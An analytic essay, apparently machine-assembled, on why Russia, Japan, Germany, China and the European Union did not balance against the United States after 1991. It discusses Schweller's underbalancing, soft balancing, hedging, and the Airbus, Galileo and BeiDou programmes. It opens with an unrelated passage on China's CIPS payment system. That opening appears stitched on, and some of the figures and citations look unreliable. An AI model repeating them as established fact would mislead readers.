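The SWIFT figures understate use of the yuan, because many payments go through China's own system, CIPS. CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan (about $27 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Bloomberg calculations reported in Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán* (2026). The value of payments it handled grew 43 percent in 2024 and 3 percent in 2025. CIPS had 19 direct members when it opened and 210 by June 2026, according to Chinese central bank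 figures in HK01's *人民幣跨境支付系統再擴張 覆蓋全球192個國家及地區* (2026).

Ding Shuang, an economist at Standard Chartered, thinks the growing membership of CIPS may matter more than its yearly volume, because banks can switch to it when they need it. A system built as insurance may therefore protect China better than its small share of payments suggests. But CIPS settles only in yuan, and Beijing controls the movement of yuan across China's borders, so a foreign government that relied on CIPS would depend on Beijing instead of Washington. India, a fellow member of the BRICS group of emerging economies, prefers trade in each country's own currency. In September 2026 it said no proposal for a common BRICS currency was under consideration.

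## Did domestic politics keep governments from balancing?

Russia relied on nuclear weapons in the 1990s partly because its government could barely pay its soldiers. Layne's 2006 list of what he had failed to foresee includes internal problems like this in Russia, China, Germany and Japan. The list doesn't explain how trouble at home stops a government from responding to danger abroad, but Schweller, whose work on bandwagoning appeared earlier, has a theory of how it does.

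### Schweller's theory of underbalancing

Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, uses the term underbalancing for cases in which a state fails to recognise a dangerous threat, chooses not to react, or responds in "paltry and imprudent ways". He argues that arming is a political decision made by politicians who have to think about rivals and voters, whereas neorealists treat the state as a single actor that sees a threat and responds to it.

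This makes him a neoclassical realist. *Neoclassical realism in European politics* (Toje and Kunz 2012) explains that such scholars agree with Waltz that a state's position in the international system is the main influence on its foreign policy, but think domestic conditions affect how it responds. Schweller names four such conditions.

- Elite consensus: whether leaders agree that a threat exists, how serious it is and what to do about it.
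- Elite cohesion: whether lasting quarrels over party, religion or ideology divide the leadership.
- Social cohesion: whether the population holds together and accepts the state's institutions.
- Government vulnerability: whether the government, or the whole regime, is in danger of losing power.

The two conditions about elites mainly affect whether a state is willing to balance, while the other two affect whether it can raise the money and soldiers. Stangler (2012) makes this distinction in *Unanswered Threats*, a review of the 2006 book that Schweller developed from his article.

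A government may fail to balance even when its leaders agree about the threat. British leaders eventually agreed that Nazi Germany was dangerous, but split over whether to appease it or ally with France and the Soviet Union, as Winston Churchill wanted. Voters mattered too. Waltz himself cites Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin's remark that his party would have lost the next election if he had called for rearmament against Germany in 1935.

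### How division slowed France in the 1930s

France had trouble with all four conditions. Herrington's *Review* (2012) of Schweller's book describes three camps among French leaders. Optimists thought Hitler was bluffing. Realists thought only the threat of war would stop him. Pessimists agreed that he was dangerous but would have let him have Eastern Europe to keep the peace in the West. Because its leaders were so divided, France could not give its eastern allies a reliable promise to fight.

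Divisions among political elites made alliances harder. France signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1935, but many conservatives feared that closer ties with Moscow would strengthen French communists, and the two countries never made detailed military plans together.

Social division made it harder to pay for arms. After the left won the election of 1936, wealthy people moved money abroad, so a government that wanted to borrow for rearmament also had to defend the franc. Governments were also weak. Herrington reports that the prime minister changed 35 times. A minister who expects to be out of office within months has little reason to fight for an arms programme that will take years.

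France did begin a large rearmament programme in 1936, and it sped up after Édouard Daladier's government defeated a general strike in November 1938 and money returned to the country. Schweller's theory would predict the faster pace, but Hitler had taken Austria and part of Czechoslovakia earlier that year, so greater fear of Germany could also explain it.

An earlier French case fits less well. Schweller argues that France was too divided to balance effectively against Germany between 1877 and 1898. Republicans, for instance, worried that a stronger army would help the Church and the royalists regain influence. Yet France formed its alliance with Russia in 1894, while these quarrels continued. Arming requires taxes and recruits, but a few ministers and generals can negotiate an alliance in secret, as the French and Russians did. Domestic division may therefore explain the lack of an arms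 race after 1991 better than it explains the lack of an alliance.

### The candidates of the 1990s

#### Russia

Russia had all four problems. Its foreign minister until 1996, Andrei Kozyrev, wanted a partnership with the West, while communists and nationalists in parliament wanted to resist it. In October 1993 President Boris Yeltsin ended a constitutional dispute by having tanks fire on the parliament building. Separatists were fighting the army in Chechnya, and most young men avoided conscription.

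The Russian economy also shrank by roughly 40 percent between 1990 and 1998. Wohlforth's theory covers part of the problem, the loss of resources. Schweller's adds that the government could not make full use of what remained. Many firms paid their taxes late, in goods, or not at all. A government with the same economy and an effective tax service could have kept a much better army.

#### Japan

Japan's constitution of 1947 renounces war and forbids "war potential". Japanese governments interpreted this as allowing forces for self-defence but little else. Amending the constitution required two-thirds of both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum. In 1976, the cabinet also limited military spending to 1 percent of output, and later cabinets mostly kept to the limit even after formally dropping it in 1987. During the Gulf War, Japan gave about $13 billion but sent no troops.

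Japanese governments were weak too. Seven men served as prime minister during the 1990s, and the socialists, who had long considered the armed forces unconstitutional, were in government for part of the decade.

But Japan's main obstacle was probably a consensus against arming. Most politicians and voters opposed a larger military role. Schweller expects disagreement among leaders to prevent balancing, but Toje and Kunz point to work by the political scientist Jack Snyder, who found that leaders sometimes can't escape a domestic consensus that conflicts with what the international system requires.

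#### Germany

Reunification in 1990 gave Germany more people and territory, but it was very expensive. Transfers to the former East Germany came to around 4 percent of national output a year, at least twice what Germany spent on its armed forces. Germany also agreed, in the treaty that settled reunification, to limit those forces to 370,000 troops. German politicians disagreed about whether the army could legally fight outside NATO territory until the constitutional court ruled on the matter in 1994.

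These were real limits, but Schweller's four conditions looked favourable to balancing in Germany. Helmut Kohl was chancellor from 1982 to 1998, the main parties supported NATO, and no part of the country was in revolt. If domestic weakness were the main obstacle to balancing, Germany should have been the most likely of the four states to balance. The cost of reunification could explain why Germany didn't start an arms race, but not why it stayed in NATO.

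#### China

Chinese leaders had split in 1989 over how to handle the protests in Tiananmen Square and remained afraid of losing power. They thought economic growth would help the Communist Party survive. In the 1980s, Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, had told the armed forces to be patient until the economy was stronger.

The Chinese state also had trouble raising money. Government revenue fell from about 31 percent of output in 1978 to about 11 percent in the mid-1990s, as market reforms reduced the profits the government took from state firms. A tax reform in 1994 reversed the decline, and revenue exceeded 20 percent of output by the early 2010s. But military spending did not rise as a share of output over the same period, so China's leaders evidently had other priorities.

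A government that planned to challenge the United States later would likely also put growth first, so the policy alone can't show whether China's leaders had put off balancing or had no interest in it.

### The European Union's unanimity rule

The European Union is a different kind of case, because Schweller's theory is about states and the Union is an organisation of them. Its members created a common foreign and security policy in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 but kept a veto over it. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, allows majority votes on some foreign policy matters, but not on decisions with military or defence implications. Every member's leader would have to agree to a common defence, including the leaders of neutral countries such as Ireland and Austria.

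Waltz expected little from Europe because of this need for consent, and he cited its failure to stop the wars in Yugoslavia. He noted that the West Europeans could not make their own military policy even when they were an organisation of six or nine states living in fear of the Soviet Union, so he saw even less hope for a larger Union under less pressure.

The Union's military plans after 1998 mostly support his argument. In 1999 its members promised that by 2003 they would be able to send up to 60,000 troops abroad within 60 days, but they never fielded such a force. They then set up battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers, which have been on standby since 2007 but have never been used. In a 2010 book, Toje called the Union a small power because its members could so seldom agree to use their capabilities.

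But the voting rule may simply reflect what governments wanted. They wrote the treaties, and most of them gave up their national currencies when they wanted a common one. They kept their vetoes on defence because they wanted control over their own armies. France and Germany could also have built a joint force outside the treaties. Waltz quotes a senior European diplomat on why no European leadership emerged: "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own."

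The Iraq war illustrates how little majority voting might have changed. France and Germany opposed the invasion in 2003, but Britain, Spain, Italy, Denmark, Portugal and most of the countries about to join the European Union supported it. A majority vote could easily have put the Union on the American side. Although the unanimity rule prevented a common European policy, there is little reason to think it kept the Union from balancing against the United States.

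Members have also found ways around the rule when they felt threatened. In May 2025, with Russia's war in Ukraine in its fourth year, they set up a €150 billion loan fund for buying arms under an emergency clause that requires only a qualified majority.

### Did these governments see a threat to answer?

Schweller's full definition of underbalancing requires "a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor" and a state whose efforts are essential to deter or defeat it. Hitler's Germany met the first requirement, and Britain and France met the second. Few people in Bonn or Tokyo would have described the United States as such an aggressor in 1995. If they felt no threat from it, as the evidence on American intentions suggests, they would have had no desire to balance for domestic politics to obstruct.

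Schweller seems to agree. In a passage of his book that Herrington quotes, he writes that one state can be so powerful that its interests are in harmony with those of the other great powers. The others don't balance against it because they are too weak and, "more important", because they see their own well-being as tied to the leader's. So Schweller did not use his own theory to explain why nobody balanced against a dominant state. Herrington thinks Schweller should have said much more about how balancing works under unipolarity.

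Stangler also objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose once the outcome is known. Schweller himself accepts that intentions are hard to infer from behaviour at the time. For the United States after 1991, the outcome is still unknown. Whether Germany's restraint comes to look prudent or foolish will depend on whether Washington ever turns on its allies.

One way to test the theory is to check whether governments began to offset American power once the domestic obstacles became smaller, as they should have if they had wanted to all along.

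This explanation fits Russia fairly well. Its economy grew by about 7 percent a year between 1999 and 2008, and Vladimir Putin brought parliament and the main television stations under his control. In 2007 he denounced the idea of a unipolar world in a speech in Munich, and Russian bombers resumed long-range patrols. Russia had objected to American policy all along. In 1995 Yeltsin told President Bill Clinton that NATO's enlargement would humiliate his country. But oil prices also rose after 1999, so Russia had more means as well as a stronger government, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

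Domestic politics doesn't explain why Japan and Germany didn't balance against the United States. In 2014 Shinzo Abe, whose government had a secure majority, reinterpreted Japan's constitution, which cleared the way for the 2015 laws on helping to defend American forces. Germany is using its looser borrowing limit mainly to fund defence against Russia. Domestic politics had restrained military spending in general in both countries, and when that restraint weakened, both armed as American allies.

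As with Wohlforth's explanation, government records from the 1990s would be a better test. The table gives examples of what to look for.

| Government | Evidence that domestic politics prevented balancing | Evidence that it saw no threat to balance against |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Military requests for forces to offset NATO, which the finance ministry refused because it had no money | Security council papers that treat Chechnya and the country's possible break-up as the main dangers |
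| Japan | Party leaders who wanted military independence from Washington but feared losing a referendum or a coalition partner | Defence plans that take American help for granted and deal only with China and North Korea |
| Germany | Ministers who wanted to offset American power but gave up because of the cost of reunification | Ministers who mainly worried that American troops would leave |
| China | Leaders who named the United States as the chief danger but delayed arming for fear of unemployment and unrest | Leaders who expected good relations and saw no need for forces against it |
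| France, within the European Union | Proposals for a force to offset American power that only another member's veto stopped | Proposals for a force to use where the United States chose not to act |

Interviews would help, but officials may remember their views of the 1990s differently after the wars in Iraq and Ukraine and Trump's presidency. Documents written at the time are more reliable. Germany and Japan generally open diplomatic files after 30 years, so historians can now begin to check the files from the first half of the decade.

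Russian and Chinese records are much harder to get access to. China's foreign ministry began opening its older files in 2004 but closed most of them again within a decade. Some of what the party has published suggests its leaders felt threatened. In November 1989 Deng told a visitor that Western countries were waging a world war "without gunsmoke" to turn socialist states capitalist. He was describing a danger to the party's rule, which more warships would have done little to reduce. Economic growth and a stronger police force would have seemed a sensible response, so even a frightened Chinese government might have had good reason to keep its military budget small.

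## Did states choose milder responses instead?

A government with good reasons not to arm against the United States can still vote against it at the United Nations, build forces that let it manage without American help, or quietly prepare in case relations worsen. Scholars call these responses soft balancing, leash-slipping and hedging. If they count as balancing, Waltz and Layne were less mistaken than the record of arms and alliances suggests.

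### Soft balancing at the United Nations

Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that the other major powers had already begun to balance mildly, using diplomacy, economic policy and international institutions to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without challenging American military strength. He warned that these measures could lay the basis for hard balancing if George W. Bush kept acting aggressively and alone.

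Paul assumed a weaker motive. In his view, no major power feared that the United States would conquer it, but all except Britain were uneasy about Bush's doctrine of preventive war, which allowed attacks on states merely suspected of developing weapons of mass destruction. He expected soft balancing under three conditions:

- The leader's power and conduct worry other states but do not yet seriously threaten their sovereignty.
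- The leader supplies economic and security benefits that nobody else can easily replace.
- The leader cannot easily retaliate, because the resistance is not open or not military.

The main instrument was the UN Security Council, where Russia, China and France each have a veto. A veto can deny a war the Council's approval, even though it cannot stop the American army, and many governments will not send peacekeepers without that approval. Paul thought many potential allies withheld troops from Iraq for this reason.

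Russia and China had tried the same approach over Kosovo in 1999. Both feared that a war on behalf of Kosovo's Albanians would set a precedent for places such as Chechnya and Tibet. They kept the Council from approving the war, but NATO bombed Serbia anyway. Most European governments, including Moscow's former allies, supported NATO because they thought Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, was the greater danger.

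The best-known case is the Iraq war. In November 2002, the UN Security Council warned Iraq of "serious consequences" if it did not disarm. Early in 2003, the United States and Britain sought a second resolution to authorise an invasion. France, Germany and Russia opposed it, and President Jacques Chirac threatened a French veto. The United States and Britain could not find a majority, so they invaded without the resolution. The German commentator Josef Joffe thought the opponents had aimed "to contain and constrain American power".

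### Four other explanations for the same conduct

Brooks and Wohlforth replied that the four other motives on their list (money, regional security, policy disputes and domestic politics) explained such conduct better. They gave little weight to speeches about a multipolar world, since a leader with any of these motives might find them useful. They looked instead at what governments were willing to give up to constrain the United States.

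Russian arms factories still depended on foreign customers, so Moscow had a commercial reason for the sales to China and India that looked like an attempt to shift military power away from the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth thought Moscow would have been just as eager to sell if Washington had cut its military budget by two-thirds. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which Russia and China set up with Central Asian states, excluded the United States but dealt mainly with borders and Islamist militants. It was the first international organisation to formally condemn the attacks of September 2001, three days after they happened.

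Russia was also building a nuclear reactor for Iran under a contract worth up to $1 billion. When the extent of Iran's secret nuclear work came to light in 2002 and 2003, Moscow pressed Tehran to accept stricter inspections and got it to agree to return the reactor's used fuel to Russia. Moscow would be unlikely to have done this if it had wanted an Iranian bomb to constrain the United States.

Countries had different motives for their positions on the Iraq war. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was behind in the polls in 2002 and needed left-wing voters who opposed the war. He refused to support an invasion even if the Security Council approved it, which would be odd if he was trying to restrain Washington through the Council. Turkey's government asked parliament to let American troops attack from Turkish soil. More members voted for the motion than against it, but 19 abstentions left it three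 votes short of the majority it needed. Russia had oil contracts and debt repayments at stake in Iraq, and joined the opposition only once France and Germany were ready to lead it.

France is the hardest case for Brooks and Wohlforth, since Chirac said openly that he wanted a multipolar world. But he had also prepared to take part in the Iraq war, and French officers had discussed sending 15,000 troops. When he learned in January 2003 that the Americans would invade whatever the weapons inspectors found, he offered to do no more than voice disapproval if they did not seek a second Security Council resolution. They sought one because Tony Blair, the British prime minister, needed it for domestic reasons. Chirac had therefore tried to avoid the confrontation that followed in the Council.

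This account is persuasive about Germany and Turkey. It is less conclusive about France, because Brooks and Wohlforth accept that France wanted to keep the Council important to have some influence over how Washington used force. They call this bargaining, and point out that France supported the Kosovo war in 1999 without the Council's approval. But France wanted that influence partly because it could not match American power, which is close to what Pape and Paul meant by soft balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth also count an action as soft balancing only if it responds to a direct threat to a state's security. That is a fair test of Pape's warning about hard balancing, but it almost rules out Paul's version in advance, since he said the major powers did not fear an attack.

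A different problem is that Paul's conditions applied about as well to Spain, Italy and Japan, which supported the invasion, as to France and Germany, which opposed it.

### An older and better case

Soft balancing seems to have worked in Latin America. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long 2015) describes how governments there tried to end frequent American interventions between 1898 and 1936 by creating international norms against them. These governments had much more to fear from the United States than France did in 2003, because American marines occupied Haiti, Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic for years at a time. In the 1930s Washington withdrew the last of these forces and accepted a rule against intervention. Diplomacy was probably not the only reason, since the Depression had also made occupations harder to afford.

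The case suggests that soft balancing is real but does not depend on unipolarity, because several great powers existed in those years. The United States did, however, dominate its own region.

Paul has since accepted part of the criticism. Paul, He and Wivel (2025), in *Soft balancing in the regions*, write that the first scholars to use the term defined it too loosely. An earlier definition by Paul even included limited arms build-ups. His newer one covers institutions, informal diplomatic partnerships and economic sanctions that make a state's aggression look less legitimate and its goals harder to achieve. A government must also use these means deliberately and consistently over time, which distinguishes soft balancing from everyday quarrels. The Iraq case looks weaker by that standard, because France and Germany were repairing relations with Washington within two years.

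Other scholars have stretched the term further. Paul and colleagues cite work that applies it to Turkey's obstruction of cooperation between NATO and the European Union. Turkey obstructed that cooperation largely because of the Cyprus dispute and its own stalled application to join the Union. Wivel uses the term for the way the Union's members bind one another through common rules, which would make it apply to the members of almost any international institution.

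### Leash-slipping by American allies

Layne assumes that the United States can easily ignore the interests of states that depend on it, and that they slip the leash by arming, both to gain independence and as insurance in case the United States becomes more dangerous. He does not think they do so because they fear an American attack. His three cases are all American allies.

After the Second World War, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, hoped to draw on Western Europe and the empire to make Britain a "third force" equal to the United States and the Soviet Union. The plan failed because Britain was too weak. Clement Attlee, then prime minister, later said that Britain had built an atomic bomb partly because it could not be "wholly in" the Americans' hands.

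Charles de Gaulle is the best example. He concluded after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that the United States dominated the world, and he wanted Western Europe to be independent of it. He developed a French nuclear force and signed a treaty with West Germany in 1963 that he hoped would lead to a common European defence. President John Kennedy worried that if Europeans had their own nuclear weapons, the Americans "might be on the outside looking in". His administration made West Germany choose between France and the United States, and the treaty lost most of its force.

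Both cases date from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union rivaled the United States, so they do not show that unipolarity causes leash-slipping. The Soviet threat could also explain why Britain and France wanted nuclear weapons, especially if they doubted the American guarantee.

### Was the European Union's defence policy aimed at Washington?

Only Layne's third case dates from after 1991. In December 1998 Britain and France agreed at Saint-Malo that the European Union should be able to take military action on its own, and the Union adopted a security and defence policy the following year. Layne sees the large force the Union then planned as the start of an army separate from NATO, and cites Chirac and other European leaders who described it that way. The American defence secretary, William Cohen, warned that NATO could become a "relic of the past". In April 2003 France, Germany, Belgium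 and Luxembourg proposed a European military headquarters, which Chirac linked to building a pole of power that could balance the United States.

Washington's fears are poor evidence of what Europeans wanted. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the Europeans were preparing for crises in which American forces might not come. The wars in Yugoslavia had shown how much they relied on those forces. Nicole Gnesotto, who directed the European Union's security institute, wrote that American involvement in crises that were not vital to the United States was "no longer guaranteed". The British government also thought that Europe's military weakness was damaging NATO.

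The forces themselves support this view. The Union planned them for peacekeeping and crises like those in the Balkans, and money spent on them could not buy the advanced weapons needed to compete with the United States. The Union's first military mission, in Macedonia in 2003, relied on NATO's planning and command. France wanted more independence from Washington, but it could not build a serious European force without Britain, which wanted to strengthen NATO.

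The broader weakness of Layne's concept of leash-slipping is that almost any capable army makes a state more independent. Layne needs evidence that a government built its forces to escape American influence, because greater independence may be only a side effect of building them.

### Hedging against the leader and between rivals

A hedging state keeps on good terms with the leader while preparing for the relationship to fail. The political scientist Brock Tessman has tried to distinguish this from balancing. On his account, a hedging policy would help the state in a future conflict with the leader, or if the leader stopped providing benefits such as safe shipping. The policy also avoids confronting the leader now, is directed from the top of government, and requires enough sacrifice to show that the government is serious. Hard and soft balancing, by contrast, both oppose the leader openly.

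Chinese energy policy is a good example. Much of China's oil arrives through sea lanes that the American navy could close in a war. In the 2000s China began to fill state oil reserves and open pipelines from Central Asia. The reserves and pipelines were expensive, but they gave Washington little to object to.

Work on South-East Asia describes a different kind of hedging, between two powers. Evelyn Goh argued that governments there wanted to avoid Chinese domination, American withdrawal and an unstable region, so they took a middle position so that they would not have to choose a side. Cheng-Chwee Kuik looks for deliberately opposing policies, some to benefit from good relations with China and others to limit the risk from it. Singapore built a naval base that can take American aircraft carriers, but it also trains with Chinese forces. Vietnam raised its relations with the United States to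 their highest formal level in 2023, alongside its existing partnership with China, and still refuses to join military alliances.

These states worry about China at least as much as about the United States, and most of them want American forces to stay in the region. Their hedging helps explain why they did not resist American power, but it is not a mild form of counterbalancing.

Hedging is also easy to find almost anywhere, because most governments try to keep their options open. Darren Lim and Zack Cooper propose leaving trade out of the definition, since nearly every state in the region trades with both powers and gives up nothing to do it. Specialists also have trouble distinguishing hedging from soft balancing. Paul and colleagues cite a study that classes Philippine policy under President Rodrigo Duterte as soft balancing against China, although part of that policy was to hedge on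 the American alliance.

### Would a weaker United States have met less resistance?

Brooks and Wohlforth's test for conduct like this is whether the state would have acted the same way if the United States had been weaker. The comparison should change only American power and hold the invasion of Iraq fixed, because a weaker United States might not have invaded at all. For Germany, the test is whether it would have opposed the same invasion by a less powerful country.

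If the state would have done less, it was probably responding to American power. If it would have done the same, it had another motive. If it would have done more, it was probably worried that the Americans could not or would not protect it. The table applies this test to the cases above, and its answers are judgements.

| Conduct | With a weaker United States | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American campaign against intervention | Less | Fear of American power |
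| German opposition to the Iraq war | About the same | Elections and disagreement over the war |
| Russian arms sales to China | About the same | Money for a failing industry |
| De Gaulle's nuclear force | Unclear | Independence from Washington, and doubts about its protection |
| European Union defence policy | The same or more | Fear of American absence |
| Chinese oil reserves and pipelines | Somewhat less | Protection against an American blockade, and against other disruptions |

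The Cold War offers a rough comparison for how allies might have treated a weaker United States in 2003. In the decade after 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of American gold to undermine the dollar-based monetary system, and America's major European allies refused to help in Vietnam. If allies obstructed Washington this much when it had a rival superpower, unipolarity isn't necessary to explain their opposition over Iraq.

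The three concepts describe real behavior, but they don't make the forecasts of 1993 right, because those forecasts were about new great powers. If every veto or peacekeeping force counted as balancing, no forecast of balancing could fail, because states have always obstructed one another. Pape's warning that soft balancing could turn into hard balancing is easier to check. More than twenty years later, France and Germany have not armed against the United States. Russia and China have, at least in part, but both had opposed the Kosovo war four years before Iraq, and by then China was already buying weapons to use against American forces.

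## Were Airbus, Galileo and BeiDou attempts to counterbalance?

A government can also reduce its dependence on the United States by paying for its own version of something that only Americans make. France and West Germany did this with airliners when they founded Airbus in 1970. The European Union did it with its satellite navigation system, Galileo, and China did it with BeiDou. These programmes matter to the 1993 forecasts because Layne thinks resistance short of an arms race could also eventually end unipolarity.

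A state can build a substitute for an American product without balancing against the United States. India and Japan also have navigation systems, though only regional ones, as Andrews notes in writing for a Chinese business school, and neither country is arming against the United States. A technology programme is better evidence of counterbalancing if its sponsors wanted it because of American power, paid more than its commercial value would justify, and can use it when Washington objects. It counts as hard balancing only if it also helps their forces fight American forces. A programme that does not may still be leash-slipping, or economic prebalancing, in which a state closes the economic and technological gap first so that it can arm later.

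### Airbus and the American lead in airliners

In the 1960s American companies made more than four-fifths of the airliners sold outside the Soviet bloc. European manufacturers built good aircraft but sold too few of each to recover their costs. In 1967 French, West German and British ministers agreed to develop an airliner together, saying this would promote technological and economic progress in Europe. Britain pulled out in 1969 and rejoined a decade later.

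*GPS versus Galileo*, an American military study, lists Airbus alongside France's nuclear force and its withdrawal from NATO's military command as French efforts to become independent of the United States. Some French leaders probably did see Airbus that way. But West Germany, an equal partner in Airbus, relied on American troops and did not want them to leave.

Governments paid most of the development costs of Airbus's early models through launch aid, a loan that the company repays from the sale of each aircraft. If the aircraft sells badly, the government loses its money. No bank would have lent on those terms. The first Airbus, the A300, entered service in 1974, but almost none sold for more than a year in 1976 and 1977. Airbus then lent four to an American airline, Eastern, which liked them and ordered 23.

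Washington treated Airbus as a trade problem. A 1992 agreement limited launch aid to a third of an aircraft's development cost. Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time in 2003, and the following year the United States took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union responded with a case about American support for Boeing. Each side won much of its case. The WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year and the European Union to put them on $4 billion of American goods. In 2021 they suspended these tariffs for five years. In 2025 Airbus delivered 793 airliners, about 57 percent of the two companies' total, and Boeing delivered 600.

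This success did not make Airbus independent of American policy. The A300 flew with American-designed engines, and later models contain many American parts. In 2016 Airbus agreed to sell Iran 100 aircraft, which required licences from the US Treasury. It had delivered three when the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and cancelled the licences.

Airbus therefore fails most of the test for counterbalancing. It began while there were still two superpowers, and Europeans would have had the same commercial reasons to build airliners even if the American armed forces had been half the size. The group that grew out of Airbus also makes military transport and tanker aircraft, but its main military customers are NATO governments.

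### Why control of GPS mattered

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American satellites that each broadcast the time and their own position. A receiver uses each signal's travel time to work out its distance from that satellite. It needs four satellites because it has to find its latitude, longitude and height and correct its own clock. A clock error of a millionth of a second would put each distance off by 300 metres, which is how far a radio signal travels in that time.

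GPS was free for anyone to use, but the US Air Force ran it. Until May 2000 the Air Force deliberately limited the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres, so that American forces would benefit from GPS more than anyone else. According to *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis 2004), the White House ended this practice early partly because it feared that other countries would build their own systems.

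By then a great deal depended on GPS. *GPS versus Galileo* reports that GPS guided 3 percent of American bombs in the 1999 Kosovo war and roughly 60 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Banks, telephone networks and power companies used its time signal. *Galileo* (Gleason 2009) cites a Dutch estimate that a two-day GPS failure would cost Europe's transport sector alone €220 million.

Europeans had first hoped for an international civilian satellite navigation system under the United Nations. The United States refused to give up control of GPS and did not want to run a second system. Europeans also remembered relying on American rockets. In the 1970s the United States would not launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, without assurances that the satellite would not compete for business with Intelsat, an international satellite organisation the Americans had set up.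 That experience persuaded Europeans to build their own rocket, Ariane.

American officials found the European case for Galileo hard to believe. Lewis, an analyst at a Washington think tank, called the likelihood that the United States would shut off GPS for Europe "nil". *GPS versus Galileo* adds that Washington had never withdrawn the signal in a war or crisis, or degraded it more than usual. Many Americans concluded that the Europeans really wanted commercial advantage or some control over American military operations.

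The Europeans had a more ordinary reason, which the Americans seem to have underrated. They wanted to be able to act without the United States, which is different from wanting to act against it. The European Commission's transport department argued that without its own system the Union would be "impotent" if it undertook a security mission that Washington did not support. President Chirac warned of "vassal status" if Europe abandoned Galileo and other space projects, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*. A European force in the Balkans might want to act while the United States stayed neutral, and it could not count on a system that another government's air force controlled.

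### The quarrel over frequencies

In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, whose staff had drafted the 1992 Pentagon guidance and who was now deputy secretary of defense, wrote to European defence ministers about Galileo. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes his warning that it would be in NATO's interest to keep Galileo off the frequencies planned for the M-code, a new military GPS signal. He asked the ministers to pass on his concerns to their countries' transport ministers, who were about to vote on the project.

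His main objection was about jamming. The United States wanted to be able to jam the satellite signals an enemy was using in a war while its own forces kept using the M-code. Galileo was to include an encrypted signal for governments, the Public Regulated Service, and the Europeans planned to put it on the same frequencies as the M-code. If an enemy gained access to that service, American forces could not jam it without also jamming the M-code. Some Americans suspected that the Europeans had planned the overlap for this reason.

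The Pentagon also thought that Europeans were spending scarce money to duplicate GPS when their armed forces lacked more urgent equipment, and it worried about China's part in the project. American companies feared that Europe would make Galileo compulsory, for instance for airliners.

The letter annoyed the European Commission. A Commission note, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*, called the American action "unjustified" but said that acceptable solutions were possible. Loyola de Palacio, the commissioner responsible, complained publicly of American pressure. In Lewis's view, the Pentagon wrongly assumed that European defence ministries had as much influence over civilian projects as it had in Washington, and the tactic often backfired.

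The German and British transport ministers held up Galileo for more than a year because they doubted that private investors would pay their share. Gleason reports that heads of government and senior European officers then pressed the ministers to go ahead, and they approved the development phase in March 2002. Relations with Washington were worsening at the time, and he thinks this gives some support to the view that Europe wanted to balance the United States to some degree.

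### What Europe gave up in 2004

By 2003, according to Lewis, the Americans had accepted that they could not stop Galileo. They had first argued that a modernised GPS would make it unnecessary, and then that it should be a subordinate part of GPS. They finally settled for two independent systems that would work together.

The two sides signed an agreement on 26 June 2004, though the United Nations' *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2004) records that it did not enter into force until December 2011. The Europeans moved their encrypted signal away from the M-code. In return, the Americans agreed to use the European design for the open civilian signal on future GPS satellites, so that one receiver could easily use both systems. The Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement* adds that each side promised to consult the other before making any civilian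 system compulsory.

This agreement is the best evidence of what the Europeans wanted. The overlap would have made it harder for American forces to deny Galileo to anyone, and Washington had already accepted that Galileo would go ahead. A government trying to offset American military power would have had good reason to keep the overlap. The European Union gave it up in return for a common civilian standard and better relations.

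Gleason studied four European decisions and judged that commercial motives and a wish for cooperation mattered most in 1999 and 2004, and that power and security did in 2002 and 2007. He calls these judgements subjective, and he took public statements at face value. He also gave little weight to words such as "autonomy" and "independence", and says his finding for 1999 might have been different if he had treated them as signs of a concern with power. Layne has the same difficulty with leash-slipping, because a government can want independence without expecting a fight.

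The events of 2007 suggest that Europe wanted Galileo for more than profit. Consultants had forecast that the private operator would be making money within three years of opening, but the plan for private finance collapsed. European governments then paid for the satellites themselves, outvoting Spain, which had tried to block the decision. The Union also officially acknowledged that year that Galileo could have military uses, as Guney notes in a master's thesis on Galileo and European defence.

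Galileo has offered a worldwide service since December 2016, eight years later than planned. The European Union spent more than €10 billion on it and a smaller companion system between 2007 and 2020. Its open signal is at least as accurate as the civilian GPS signal, but it has not made Europe fully independent of the United States. When most of the service failed for about a week in July 2019, few people noticed, because their receivers switched to GPS. In 2024 the Union had to launch four Galileo satellites on American rockets, because Ariane 6 was late and Russian rockets were no longer available.

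When Britain left the European Union, it lost the right to help build Galileo's encrypted service and automatic access to it. The British government considered building its own system, at an estimated cost of £3–5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020. Britain was on good terms with the rest of Europe and still objected to depending on a system it did not control, so such an objection need not imply hostility.

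### BeiDou and the missiles of 1996

The usual story of BeiDou begins with the Taiwan crisis of March 1996. In Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a retired Chinese officer said that China fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan and that the first hit its target, but that the Chinese lost track of the other two because the United States had denied them GPS. He said this "unforgettable humiliation" for the army prompted China to build its own system.

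The evidence for this account is thin. Chan does not name the officer, at least in the opening of the article, and the account appeared long after the event. A later retelling, the South China Morning Post's *Was China's military modernisation driven by its 'humiliation' in 1996?*, relies on unnamed military sources and "suggestions" of deliberate disruption. Andrews calls the incident "alleged". Chan's article also attributes the crisis to a proposal for "state-to-state" relations with China that Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, did not make until 1999.

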